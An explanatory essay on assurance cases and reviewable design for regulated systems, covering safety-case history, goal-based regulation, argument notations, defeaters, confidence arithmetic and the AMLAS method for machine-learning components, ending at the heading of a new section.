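# Assurance Cases and Reviewable Design for AI Systems Under Regulation

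## What is the difference between asserting a property and demonstrating it?

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated context. Operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways write such cases to persuade a regulator that an installation is safe enough to run, and since 2024 researchers and developers have been applying the method to advanced AI. Reviewable design means building a system, and organising the work around it, so that outsiders can later check who decided what, and how. People need both methods because those who must permit a system, or live with its decisions, usually did not build it and have little evidence beyond the builder's word.

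Suppose two suppliers offer a company face recognition gates for its office lobby. One says only "our system is fair", which gives an outsider nothing specific to check. The other defines fair, for this lobby, as wrongly refusing women and men, and employees of different skin tones, at nearly the same rate. It states the largest gap it will accept, provides test results with a description of the faces and cameras used, and states its assumption that a guard will be there who can let in anyone the gate refuses. All of this may be wrong, but an outsider can rerun the test, argue that equal refusal rates are the wrong definition of fairness, or visit the lobby to see whether there is a guard.

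IntelliVision advertised its face recognition software as having "zero gender or racial bias". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, alleged that the company had no testing to support this claim, and that the software's error rates in public tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology differed by sex and region of birth. The company also had not said what it meant by bias. Commissioner Ferguson (2024) addressed this omission in his *Concurring Statement*, writing that the company had to substantiate "all reasonable interpretations" that consumers might have put on the phrase (quoted in a legal commentary on Mondaq). The final FTC order, which settled the allegations, forbids the company to claim a lack of bias unless competent and reliable testing supports the claim. It does not set a level of fairness that the software must reach.

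A normative property is one that a system ought to have, such as fairness, safety or lawfulness. People have to define such a property before they can measure it, which is why the more careful supplier began with a definition. A claim is a statement in an assurance case that can be true or false and needs support. Evidence is anything offered to support a claim, such as a test result, a record, an analysis or a field observation. The operating context is the conditions, users and uses that the supplier's claims cover, here one lobby with its staff and lighting. The same gate at a football ground would need a new case, or at least a careful review of the old one.

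The argument in an assurance case explains why the evidence is enough to support the claim. The computer scientist John Rushby regards making this argument explicit as the method's main novelty. In *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (2015), he compares the method with DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft, which list 71 objectives for the most critical programs but give no rationale for them. Airliners are extremely safe, so the objectives presumably work, yet "we do not really know why they are effective". This matters little as long as each new aircraft resembles the last, but once the technology changes, nobody can tell which objectives still work.

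A safety case is an assurance case whose main claim is that the system is acceptably safe. The British Ministry of Defence asks that the case be "compelling, comprehensible and valid" for a given application in a given environment, and most later definitions are based on that wording. Engineers invented the safety case first and later extended the idea to security, environmental harm and other properties.

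### Rules that fix the means and rules that fix the aim

How much a maker has to demonstrate depends on how the regulator writes the rules. Prescriptive regulation specifies the means, but goal-based regulation sets an aim and leaves the maker to find the means and show that they work. Penny, Eaton and colleagues (2001) give the example of a cliff in *The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation*. A prescriptive rule would require a rail one metre high along the edge, while a goal-based rule would require that people be kept from falling over.

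Prescriptive rules work well when the hazard is familiar and does not change. In 1862 the beam of a pumping engine broke at Hartley Colliery and blocked the only shaft, and 204 miners suffocated. Parliament then required every seam to have at least two shafts or outlets, as Rushby recounts, a rule that any inspector could easily check. Wilkinson (2002), then an offshore safety official in Australia, gives another example in *Safety Cases*. The British power press rules of 1965 prohibited using a press after its tools were set until an appointed person had tested every safety device. Many people credited those rules with a dramatic fall in accidents, though Wilkinson doubts that they would have achieved as much without active inspectors.

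Prescriptive rules suit software badly. Penny and colleagues, who were drafting rules for air traffic control software, observe that such rules are based on past experience and reflect the best practice of the year they were written. In a fast-moving field, they can prevent a developer from using methods that have since become better. A rule that set the tests for language models in 2022 would have said little about models that browse the web and act for their users. Prescriptive rules also create a legal problem, because a firm that has carried out every required step has met its duty. If an accident follows, the blame falls on the rule and whoever wrote it.

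Some aims are also hard to itemise, however slowly things change. *Goals-Based and Rules-Based Approaches to Regulation* (Decker, 2018), a review for the British government, gives the example of nursing homes, where regulators wanted "a homelike environment" but could not capture it in a list of requirements. Fairness and respect for people seem similarly hard to specify, unlike the height of a rail.

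Goal-based regulation puts the burden of proof on the maker almost automatically. An inspector can check for a rail if the rule requires one, but if the rule is only that nobody falls, the inspector has nothing to compare the site with until the owner, who knows it best, explains what stops people from falling. Gaétan Caron, of Canada's National Energy Board, told a parliamentary committee that keeping to the speed limit does not mean that you are driving safely, and that the operator has to prove that its specific solution for a specific well is safe (testimony reproduced on openparliament.ca). *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (Kelly, 2003) describes the same change across Europe, with responsibility moving back to developers and operators.

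The air traffic rules require safety to be demonstrated as well as achieved. The service provider's objective is to reduce the risks of its software to a tolerable level and to make them "as low as reasonably practicable", a British legal standard that lets cost count against further precautions but demands more spending as the risk grows. The regulator's objective is to have arguments and evidence available that show this. A provider could therefore build a safe system and still fail because it cannot show that the system is safe. Penny and colleagues also set five levels of rigour according to the danger, and at the higher levels they expect a second, independent argument because a single source of evidence may support a claim only up to a limit. Testing, for instance, cannot convincingly show that software will run for much more than about 100,000 hours between failures.

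In the regimes that Wilkinson describes, a competent and independent regulator scrutinises the safety case and may prohibit the activity if the case has serious shortcomings, so firms are not regulating themselves. Once the regulator accepts the case, the operator commits an offence if it runs the plant in any way that departs from it. The operator is therefore bound by detailed rules that it wrote for its own plant and had to defend.

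There is still a respectable case for prescription, because precise rules give firms certainty and limit officials' discretion. Decker reports that under goal-based regimes, smaller firms have sometimes done too much or too little, an industry of compliance consultants has grown up, and some firms have mistaken the move to goals for softer enforcement. Almost every regime mixes the two styles. Coglianese and Menzies, who worked on a US National Academies study of safety regulation, call labels such as "prescriptive" ambiguous and often misleading.

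There is little evidence on which style of rule makes people safer. Decker found little systematic empirical work, and Rae and McDermid (2012), in *Goal-Based Safety Standards*, asked whether the facts favour either side but drew no definitive conclusion. So the preference for goal-based rules in AI rests on reasoning about the pace of change and who holds the knowledge. It also assumes that regulators can tell a good argument from a bad one.

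### From Windscale to frontier AI

The safety case began in British nuclear power. After a reactor at Windscale, in north-west England, caught fire in 1957, the industry began to write safety cases for its designs. The Nuclear Installations Act of 1965 then required a licence for operation. One standard licence condition requires an adequate safety case, and current guidance from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) also cites conditions that require the safety case to be reviewed periodically.

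The general philosophy came later, and no disaster prompted it. In 1972 a government-appointed committee under Lord Robens reviewed health and safety law and concluded that those who create risks should control them and that regulations should set goals. Two years later an explosion at the Flixborough chemical works killed 28 people. British officials drafted rules that would have required something close to a safety case from hazardous plants, but a European directive prompted by the 1976 release of dioxin at Seveso in Italy superseded the drafts and spread the British ideas across the continent. The directive did not cover offshore oil. In 1988 the Piper Alpha platform exploded in the North Sea, killing 167 men, and Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended safety cases for offshore installations as well.

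Railways adopted safety cases next. Kelly's *Introduction to Safety Cases* (2011) counts the Clapham rail crash among the accidents that forced the rethinking, but adds that these industries already had safety standards, often prescriptive codes. High-rise housing adopted safety cases after the 2017 fire at Grenfell Tower in London killed 72 people. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists cars, aviation, medicine and defence among the other users.

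The method took its present form because of computers. Early nuclear safety cases were narratives about a design. In the late 1970s Britain considered an American reactor type in which computers performed more of the functions, including the emergency shutdown, and the engineers had no good way to fit a computer into the narrative. According to Rushby, they responded by requiring an explicit argument from the evidence to the safety goals. Even then, writers tended to bury the argument in prose. Three British researchers who had studied industrial cases reported in 1995 that they always had to annotate and cross-reference the text to extract the argument. During the 1990s, specialists turned to diagrams and hierarchies of claims.

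The latest extension of safety cases is to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, which developers train for many tasks rather than for one defined system. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) proposed that developers use safety cases to explain why such models are safe enough, both in their own policies and under government regulation. The UK AI Security Institute made safety cases a research agenda that year, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have written them into their safety frameworks.

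Some specialists from the older industries, including Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that much of this work uses the name "safety case" but omits most of the method. In one published template, the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. Their larger complaint is that many AI safety cases justify a finished model at release, on the ground that the developer tested it and found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and test flights without a crash are only one step in showing this. The usual reason for adopting safety cases in AI is their record in dangerous industries, and Feakins and colleagues argue that this reason no longer holds if AI developers leave out the techniques behind that record.

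The critics grant that the evaluations in this literature are rigorous and that Buhl and colleagues briefly discuss a system's life before and after release. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has a more basic objection, that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence because writing safety cases distorts how they think. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper case gathers evidence on risk throughout development. That answers Greenblatt only if developers start the case early, which is what the critics find missing. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) offers a remedy from the traditional side, an argument pattern that covers the whole system, not just the model.

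### The argument beforehand and the records afterwards

No matter how early the work starts, the main argument is written before most users have tried the system, and it can be wrong. Wilkinson reports that inspectors often found safety cases that did not match the installation. Some well-run plants had poor documents, and some poor plants had documents that made them look better than they were. The best-known failure of a safety case is that of the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006 despite having one.

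Testing the argument against what happened takes records that somebody has to plan for. A decision process is reviewable if it keeps the records outsiders need to assess both the process as a whole and individual decisions. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, took the idea from English administrative law, under which judges who review an official's decision look at the process that led to it and at what followed. They apply it to systems that include a trained model, in companies as well as in government, and they want records of what both people and software did, from the commissioning of the system to any later investigation.

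They argue that explaining how the model works is not enough, because the problem often lies elsewhere, such as in a bad assumption about how staff would use the output. Much of the missing information is missing because nobody thought to write it down. Recording everything would not solve this, since too many logs can overwhelm a reviewer, and logs also create privacy problems.

An assurance case shows which records matter. In the office lobby, the supplier assumed that a guard would let in people whom the gate had wrongly refused. So the company should log each refusal, what the guard did next and how long the employee waited. If the log shows after six months that the guards hardly ever overrule the gate, the fairness claim is doubtful, however good the laboratory results were. The assurance case also depends on records. The air traffic rules of Penny and colleagues require that all evidence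 come from known versions of the software and data. Without a record of versions, nobody can tell whether the test that supports the claim was run on the system now in use.

A system is deployable under scrutiny when its operator can answer a regulator, a court or an auditor well enough to keep it running, or can find out that it must stop. A regulator may want to know whether the overall risk is acceptable, a court whether one decision about one person was lawful, and an auditor whether staff followed the written procedure. Cobbe and colleagues therefore hold that the right records to keep depend on who will ask for the account. South Wales Police had no adequate answer in 2020, when the Court of Appeal ruled its use of live face recognition unlawful, in part because the force had never satisfied itself that the software was free of bias.

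Recognizing that a system must stop also takes preparation, because an operator under pressure to keep it running will usually find a reason to do so. For the lobby, the company could decide in advance how large the gap in refusal rates must be before it switches off the gates and goes back to badges.

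## How does an assurance case lead from evidence to a conclusion?

Suppose a city uses a model to flag benefit applications for staff to check. A flag delays payment, so the city wants to limit flags on applications that are in order. It claims that the model flags at most 5% of them. Auditors draw applications at random, examine each one fully and find 600 that are in order. The model had flagged 18 of these, or 3.0%.

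That figure describes 600 files, but the city's claim covers every sound application, audited or not. Statistics can justify much of the step from the sample to the claim. The exact 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1.8% to about 4.7%. If the true rate were as high as 4.7%, only about one random sample in 40 would contain 18 flags or fewer. Since 4.7% is below the limit, the audit supports the claim, but only narrowly. With 20 flags, the interval would have extended past 5%.

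The calculation assumes that the auditors drew the sample at random, that they judged correctly which applications were in order, and that the city still runs the version of the model they audited. An assurance case has to state these assumptions and support them, because the arithmetic cannot show whether they are true.

### Toulmin and the two notations

In the 1950s the philosopher Stephen Toulmin identified six elements of an argument of this kind. According to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, all the notations for safety arguments build on them. The data are the supporting facts, such as the 18 flags in 600 files, and the claim is the conclusion. The warrant is the reason the data bear on the claim, in this case that a random sample of this size usually resembles the whole. Sampling theory is the backing for that warrant. A rebuttal names circumstances in which the claim might fail,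 and a qualifier expresses how strongly the arguer holds the claim, as in "with 95% confidence".

Rushby thinks Toulmin's influence on assurance cases is unfortunate. Toulmin was concerned with disputes in fields such as ethics and aesthetics, where people may not agree on the premises, and he stopped treating reasoning as separate from subject matter. In classical logic, anyone who accepts the premises of a valid argument must accept its conclusion, whatever the subject. Rushby wants to keep this principle for engineering. That seems right for flight software, but less obviously right for a claim about fairness, where the parties may well disagree about the premises.

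Engineers usually draw the argument as a diagram. The two common notations are Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which began at the University of York in the early 1990s, and Claims-Argument-Evidence (CAE), from the British consultancy Adelard. The two have different terms for much the same parts of an argument.

| Part of the case | GSN | CAE | The city's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement to support | Goal (rectangle) | Claim | The model flags at most 5% of sound applications |
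| Step from support to statement | Strategy (parallelogram) | Argument | Infer the overall rate from a random sample |
| Evidence | Solution (circle) | Evidence | Audit report: 18 flags in 600 files |
| Setting in which to read the statement | Context | Description attached to the claim | This city, this benefit, a definition of "in order" |
| Premise without support | Assumption (oval marked A) | Assumption or side-claim | The auditors' labels are correct |
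| Reason for choosing this approach | Justification (oval marked J) | Text attached to the argument | Auditors can examine 600 files fully, but not all of them |

In GSN a solid arrowhead links a goal to whatever supports it, and a hollow one links it to its context. The arrows may not form a loop, since a goal would then support itself. A hollow diamond under a goal marks a line of argument that the writer has not yet developed. CAE arrows run the other way, from the support up to the claim. Rushby finds a more substantial difference in use, with CAE users putting more into the written justification of each step and GSN users relying more on the structure of the diagram. He complains that neither notation fully fixes the meaning of its elements, so engineers working on separate parts of a large case may read the same box differently.

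The British Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), which defines GSN, cautions that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true. The benefit of drawing it is that a critic can point to the box he disputes.

Real cases have many more boxes than the city's. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* works through a case for an insulin pump, using a six-step method that Tim Kelly devised at York. The writer states the top claim, that the pump is "adequately safe for routine use", and then defines its terms. "Adequately safe" means that the maker has reduced every hazard as low as reasonably practicable. Next the writer chooses a strategy, which for the pump is to deal with each hazard separately, and states where the list of hazards comes from. The three hazards in the pump's hazard log are low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. Each becomes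 a new claim, and the writer repeats the steps until every branch reaches a claim that evidence can support directly.

### Attacking the case

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, its evidence, or the step from the evidence to the claim. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby compare defeaters to the hazards of a machine, which engineers must search for systematically. Their paper *Assurance 2.0* (2020) distinguishes two kinds. An undercutting defeater breaks the link between the evidence and the claim, though the claim may still be true. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false.

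The city's random sample is the easiest part of its case to undercut. Perhaps the auditors drew only from online applications because the paper ones were stored in another building. If a quarter of sound applications arrive on paper and the model flags 12% of those, the overall rate is 5.25%. The city would then be over its limit even though the audit of online applications had no errors.

Errors in the labels are harder to spot. Auditors who can see the flags may look harder at flagged applications and find some trivial fault, and every sound application they wrongly fault drops out of the count. Thirteen such mistakes would be enough to make the claim false, because the true figure would then be 31 flags in 613 sound applications, or 5.1%. The city could answer this defeater by having other auditors re-judge the faulted applications with the flags hidden.

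The third assumption fails if the supplier has updated the model since the audit. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a similar case, in which engineers had validated a test oracle, the means of judging whether a test result is correct, on the previous version of a system. If the requirements have changed since, even thorough validation on that version provides no evidence of how the oracle handles the changed requirements. The city therefore needs to repeat the audit after an update unless it can show that the update makes no difference.

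A second audit that found 30 flags in 400 sound applications would be a rebutting defeater, because a rate of 7.5% is too far above the limit to be explained by chance.

*A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) can help with the search by classifying defeaters from published safety cases, although no user study has yet validated the classification. Even with such a list, people may not want to find faults in their own work. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0*, accept that the people who judge a case are also prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as favouring what they already believe. One remedy is to ask a separate team to write a countercase, which argues that the top claim is false. That team has an easier job than the team defending the claim because it needs only one strong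 defeater.

### What testing can and cannot show

A few hundred files are enough to test a limit of 5%. Rare failures are much harder to rule out. Suppose the city also claims that its system loses fewer than 1 application in 10,000, and that it has never seen one go missing. If the failure rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

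(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons, who might otherwise read too much into a complication rate of zero. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a disaster can rule out only rates above about 3%. (The rule uses a one-sided limit. The two-sided interval from the city's audit would make it about 3.7/n.)

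To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, the city needs about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 if there is a single failure. If it receives 20,000 applications a year, even 30,000 trials would take eighteen months. The trials must also resemble real use and be independent, because sending the same form through the system 30,000 times would provide little more evidence than sending it once.

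For the most dangerous systems, the testing required is impractically long. Regulators expect that no airliner of a given type will ever suffer a catastrophic failure condition. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) translates this into a rate of at most one critical failure in a billion hours. After n hours without a failure, and in the absence of other information, the chance of getting through another n hours is only about even. Engineers would therefore have to test for about a billion hours, or 115,000 years. Even with 1,000 copies running at once, the testing would take more than a century.

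In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked whether anything else could fill the gap. They considered reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the failures that engineers find and fix, as well as models of a system's structure and appeals to good engineering practice. Each has limits, and combining them raises the reliability that engineers can demonstrate, but not by enough. They concluded that there was no way to validate such extreme reliability for complex software.

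Yet airliners have an excellent safety record. Bloomfield and Rushby's explanation is that engineers have other information. If they are already 95% confident that the software contains no critical fault, then n hours without a failure justify expecting about 10n more. A regulator also initially needs assurance only for the first few aircraft and the first few months, not for the whole life of the fleet. Experience in service then supports the next period. By this reasoning, 10,000 hours of testing might be enough.

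The saving depends on that initial 95%, which has to come from outside the test results. Engineers have to justify it by understanding the design almost completely, reviewing it, and sometimes proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. Even a proof doesn't show that the specification was right.

### How doubt accumulates

The city's conclusion depends on five claims: the statistical method is sound, the sample is random, the labels are correct, the model version is unchanged, and nothing else could have misled the auditors. Suppose the city's analysts are 95% sure of each claim. If the five are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. A reviewer who checks the claims one at a time will find nothing alarming, even though there is about a 23% chance that at least one is false. The analysts would need to be about 99% sure of each claim to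 be 95% sure of all five.

The claims may not be independent, since a careless audit team could spoil both the sample and the labels. A safer calculation adds the doubts. Five doubts of 5% add up to 25%, so confidence in all five claims together is at least 75%, however the claims are related. It cannot exceed 95%, the confidence in any one claim.

The 77% is confidence that the argument holds, not that its conclusion is true. If the labels turn out to be wrong, the model may still flag fewer than 5% of sound applications, but the city would have no good grounds for claiming that it does.

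### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, separates questions that a single percentage combines. Assessors first check whether the reasoning is logically sound and whether each piece of evidence carries enough weight. They also examine the defeaters and any remaining doubts. They calculate a degree of confidence only after these steps, and only if it is useful.

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* describes most safety arguments as inductive, meaning that the support makes the conclusion likely but doesn't guarantee it. But Bloomfield and Rushby want every step to be deductive, so that a claim must be true if the claims supporting it are true. They argue that a step that only suggests its conclusion leaves a gap in the reasoning, where a safety flaw can go unnoticed.

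Side-claims close gaps in the argument between evidence and conclusion. A random sample, correct labels and an unchanged model do not strictly guarantee that the city's audit is sound, because something else might have gone wrong. The city could add the side-claim that there are no other sources of error, but it would then have to search for them to support that claim. Some doubt would remain, but the side-claim is still useful because it gives critics a specific statement to challenge.

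To keep cases manageable, the method originally allowed only five kinds of step. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, and concretion makes a vague claim precise, as when the city replaces "rarely troubles honest applicants" with "at most 5%". Substitution replaces a claim about one thing, such as a design, with a claim about another, such as the finished product. The other two are calculation and the incorporation of evidence. Because the structure is so restricted, software can check that the argument is valid, meaning that its parts connect properly, but people still have to judge whether the premises are true.

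Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish evidence that is "something measured" from evidence that is "something useful". One of their examples comes from the Second World War, when the US Army Air Force wanted to know where to put more armour on its planes. Bullet holes were counted only on planes that returned from combat. These had 1.73 holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines, which seemed to favour armouring the fuselage. The statistician Abraham Wald advised putting the armour where there were no holes, because planes with heavy engine damage had not come back.

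Assessors must then weigh the evidence by asking how well it discriminates between the claim and its opposite. One measure, which I. J. Good and Alan Turing used in wartime codebreaking, is

log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]

Here P(E | C) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(E | not C) is the probability if it is false. Exactly 18 flags in 600 files is about 19 times as probable if the true rate is 3% as if it is just over 5%, so the audit discriminates well between those two rates. A letter from the supplier praising the model would be about as likely whether the claim was true or false, so its weight would be close to zero. Bloomfield and Rushby do not require numbers, and in most cases they would accept "low", "medium" or "high".

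When anyone attaches a defeater to a claim, the claim counts as unsupported until someone addresses the objection. If the defeater proves correct, the developers have to change the argument or the system itself. If it proves mistaken, they keep it on file with their answer for later reviewers who have the same concern. They may also accept a defeater as a residual doubt if they can show that the risk is small enough. Small doubts can add up, so a hundred unresolved warnings from a code-checking program might be unacceptable even if ten might be acceptable. The aim is an "indefeasible" case, in which no credible doubt remains that would change the decision.

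Specialists disagree about how much resolving a defeater, or objection, should increase confidence in an assurance case. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes one view, that finding and answering an objection should add some confidence. That seems reasonable when the objection was serious, but a long list of answered objections may just mean that the writers picked easy ones.

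Indefeasibility is also a judgement, and people can be confident in it and still be wrong. In 2020 Bloomfield and Rushby reported "some success" in training engineers and managers in these ideas. This is encouraging, but it is the inventors' own account and includes no comparison with other methods.

### Attempts to compute one figure

A single figure for confidence would still be useful. Regulators accept less rigour for less dangerous systems, and a figure could help them judge how much confidence they lose when a developer leaves out a test. Many researchers have proposed ways to calculate such a figure, but Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway found that all twelve methods they examined could give implausible results.

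Some of these methods use Dempster-Shafer theory, which lets an assessor leave some belief uncommitted. An assessor with moderate evidence that the city's labels are correct, and none that they are wrong, might put 0.6 on "correct" and 0.4 on "don't know". Ordinary probability would require putting the 0.4 on "wrong". Combining evidence from several sources is more difficult. The original rule for doing so assumes the sources are independent, and researchers have proposed many alternatives. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, take this as a sign that nobody has settled the details. They also think the theory suits weighing evidence better than it suits the logical reasoning built on it.

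Other methods use Bayesian belief networks, diagrams in which each arrow stands for a dependence between probabilities. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example in which a faulty specification can spoil both a program and the oracle that judges its tests. In their model, a faulty program passes its tests 33% of the time. If the engineers first insist on a specification that looks easy to test against, this falls to 13%. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that the input probabilities were "plucked from the air", so neither percentage describes a real program. But the exercise shows that the oracle is the weak point, which an engineer could easily miss in a diagram that treats every claim separately. Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli have proposed generating such networks automatically from the assurance case. Bloomfield and Rushby object that the case does not record how its claims depend on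 one another, so somebody still has to work that out.

Their earlier method multiplied the confidence in all the claims, as in the 77% above, or added up the doubts. In 2025 they stopped recommending either calculation for general use, because both give very low figures for any large case and neither depends much on how the argument works. They now argue that the right formula depends on why a claim has several supporting claims. Their example has three supporting claims, held with confidence of 90%, 85% and 80%. In the table, c is confidence in a claim and d is doubt, or 1 − c.

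| How the supporting claims relate | Formula | Confidence in the claim above |
|---|---|---|
| All needed, relation between them unknown | 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + d₃) | At least 55% |
| All needed, and independent | c₁ × c₂ × c₃ | 61% |
| Each covers an equal, separate part of the problem | (c₁ + c₂ + c₃) / 3 | 85% |
| Each supports the whole claim by an independent route | 1 − (d₁ × d₂ × d₃) | 99.7% |

The same three judgements can yield anything from 55% to 99.7%, depending on how the assessor thinks the claims are related. The city's five claims must all hold, so multiplying their probabilities is still right if the claims are independent.

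The highest figure in the table is the easiest to abuse. If testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and an automated analysis of the code gives 90%, the formula for independent routes gives 99.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply this figure by the assessor's confidence that the two methods are diverse and independent. If that confidence is 90%, the result is 89.5%, lower than the figure for testing alone.

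*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to a safety case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. One claim in it was that the developer would take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. This required detecting a novel attack within a day, revising the safety case within five days and taking the system offline within one more day. Bloomfield and Rushby report that the assessors' confidence in these steps was 48%, 81% and 56%. Each step depends on the one before it, so these figures should be multiplied, which gives about 22%.

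A figure of 22% is not reassuring, but Bloomfield and Rushby do not specify what figure would be enough. They attach little significance to the absolute values and use the calculation mainly to compare arguments. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* leaves practitioners to set a threshold for each system according to the risk of deploying it.

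## What must be argued when part of the system was trained rather than specified?

Programmers write a car's brake software from a specification, and testers can check the finished program against it. Nobody can write a complete specification for recognising a pedestrian. One frame from an HD camera contains more than six million numbers, and no engineer could list all the combinations that represent a pedestrian. Developers instead collect images, have people mark the pedestrians in them, and use a learning algorithm to find the pattern.

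Developers who train an image classifier assume that some unknown function f gives the correct label y for any image x. Given n labelled examples, (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ), a training algorithm adjusts another function, h, until its errors on those examples are small. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this as replacing detailed specifications with representative data. Because nobody can write f down, testers can compare h with f only on labelled images.

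A trained model's behaviour depends on which examples its developers had. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) mentions a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure. Its reported accuracy was very high, but 93.6% of the patients in its training data were male. Reading the code would not show a reviewer how well the model works for women.

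Failures also tend to appear in conditions that nobody tested. A car may be allowed to drive in fog and on ice, yet its developers will probably have no images of a vehicle approaching on the wrong side of an icy road in fog. The car could fail there without any part malfunctioning. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues explain in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) that ISO 26262, the established safety standard for cars, covers hazards caused by malfunctions. A newer standard, ISO 21448, covers systems that are dangerous even when they work as designed, for instance because they perceive too little.

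McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues argue in *The Safety of Autonomy* that autonomy does not undermine existing safety processes, but that engineers must supplement them where machine learning handles perception and decisions.

### AMLAS, from requirement to road

AMLAS, which Hawkins and colleagues developed at the University of York, is one such supplement. It covers the trained component in six stages, each ending in a piece of argument drawn in GSN. The table applies the stages to a detector for pedestrians at a crossing, mostly using examples from Hawkins and colleagues.

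| Stage | Claim about the detector | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | From 50 metres away, it identifies pedestrians on or close to the crossing in their correct position | The car's hazard analysis sets this requirement; the later stages show that the detector meets it |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable targets capture that requirement, such as 93% accuracy and a position within 5 pixels, in all defined lighting and for any pose | Expert review; simulation of a car whose detector meets the targets |
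| 3. Data | The images are good enough to train and test such a detector | Data requirements; a log of how the team collected and labelled images; checks for gaps |
| 4. Training | The developers chose and trained the model suitably, and it meets the targets on images held back from training | Development log; internal test results |
| 5. Verification | It meets each target on images that its developers have never seen | Independent tests; a log showing how the testers kept the images secret; sometimes mathematical proof |
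| 6. Deployment | It still meets the requirement once it is part of the car, and goes on doing so in use | Tests of the whole car in realistic scenarios; a log of expected errors and how the car copes with them |

The requirement in stage 1 does not mention machine learning, since the car must locate pedestrians whatever technology it uses. Engineers can set a less demanding requirement for the detector if a radar also detects pedestrians or a driver supervises, but they have to allow for drivers' tendency to trust automation too much. AMLAS assumes that the car's hazard analysis is correct. If that analysis overlooked people in wheelchairs, the car could still be dangerous even if the AMLAS argument had no faults.

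Stage 2 turns a statement about people into numerical targets. The detector draws a box around each pedestrian, and one York target is that no box may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain the whole person. Such targets are necessary because nobody can measure safety directly in a model. They can also mislead, since an accuracy figure counts all errors equally, even though misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 is much less dangerous than misreading it as 70.

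For the data, Hawkins and colleagues require relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. To be relevant, images for the detector must be taken from about the height of a car's camera, which rules out aerial photographs. Completeness is harder to achieve. Their road-sign example has 43 signs, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. The data will almost certainly lack some of them, such as a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. The developers must then fill the gap or explain why it does not matter. They cannot film a child running in front of a fast car, so they may have to simulate the scene and show that the simulation is realistic enough.

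Labels matter as much as images. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of eye scans in which three specialists labelled the images by majority vote. When the same specialists settled their disagreements by discussion instead, the same model made 30% fewer errors.

Developers usually train several models and choose among them. One model may miss fewer pedestrians, while another may brake less often for shadows. The choice is therefore partly a decision about safety, and the developers should record their reasons in the log. If internal tests show that the model fails in bright sunlight, the team may return to stage 3 and collect more sunny images.

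Verification needs people who try to make the model fail, using difficult but realistic cases that they keep from the developers. Developers who saw these cases could train the model to handle those particular images without fixing the general weakness. Mathematical proof helps less than it does with conventional software. A proof might establish that the model's answer for one image stays the same if no pixel value changes by more than 0.06, but Hawkins and colleagues point out that an engineer can learn little from this about how the model performs in rain.

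At stage 6 the rest of the car can compensate for some of the model's errors. One York design accepts what the detector reports in the majority of a series of frames. If the detector is right in 93% of frames and its errors are independent, a majority of five frames will be right about 99.7% of the time. But consecutive frames are nearly identical, so a detector that misses a pedestrian in a dark coat in one frame will probably miss her in the next. The true figure could be much closer to 93%, and only tests on sequences of frames can measure it.

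Borg and colleagues believe they were the first, other than its inventors, to use AMLAS comprehensively. Their open-source system, SMIRK, detects pedestrians and brakes in an emergency, though only in a simulator. They deliberately kept the operating context minimal, but the safety case was still large, with 34 pieces of evidence. They found that simulated training images were a particularly weak source of negative examples, the things a detector should learn to ignore. They also learned that the whole team had to agree on the essential trade-offs in the formula for choosing the best model. SMIRK shows that outsiders can follow AMLAS to the end, but it is not evidence that cars certified this way have fewer accidents.

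### The whole vehicle and the edge of its context

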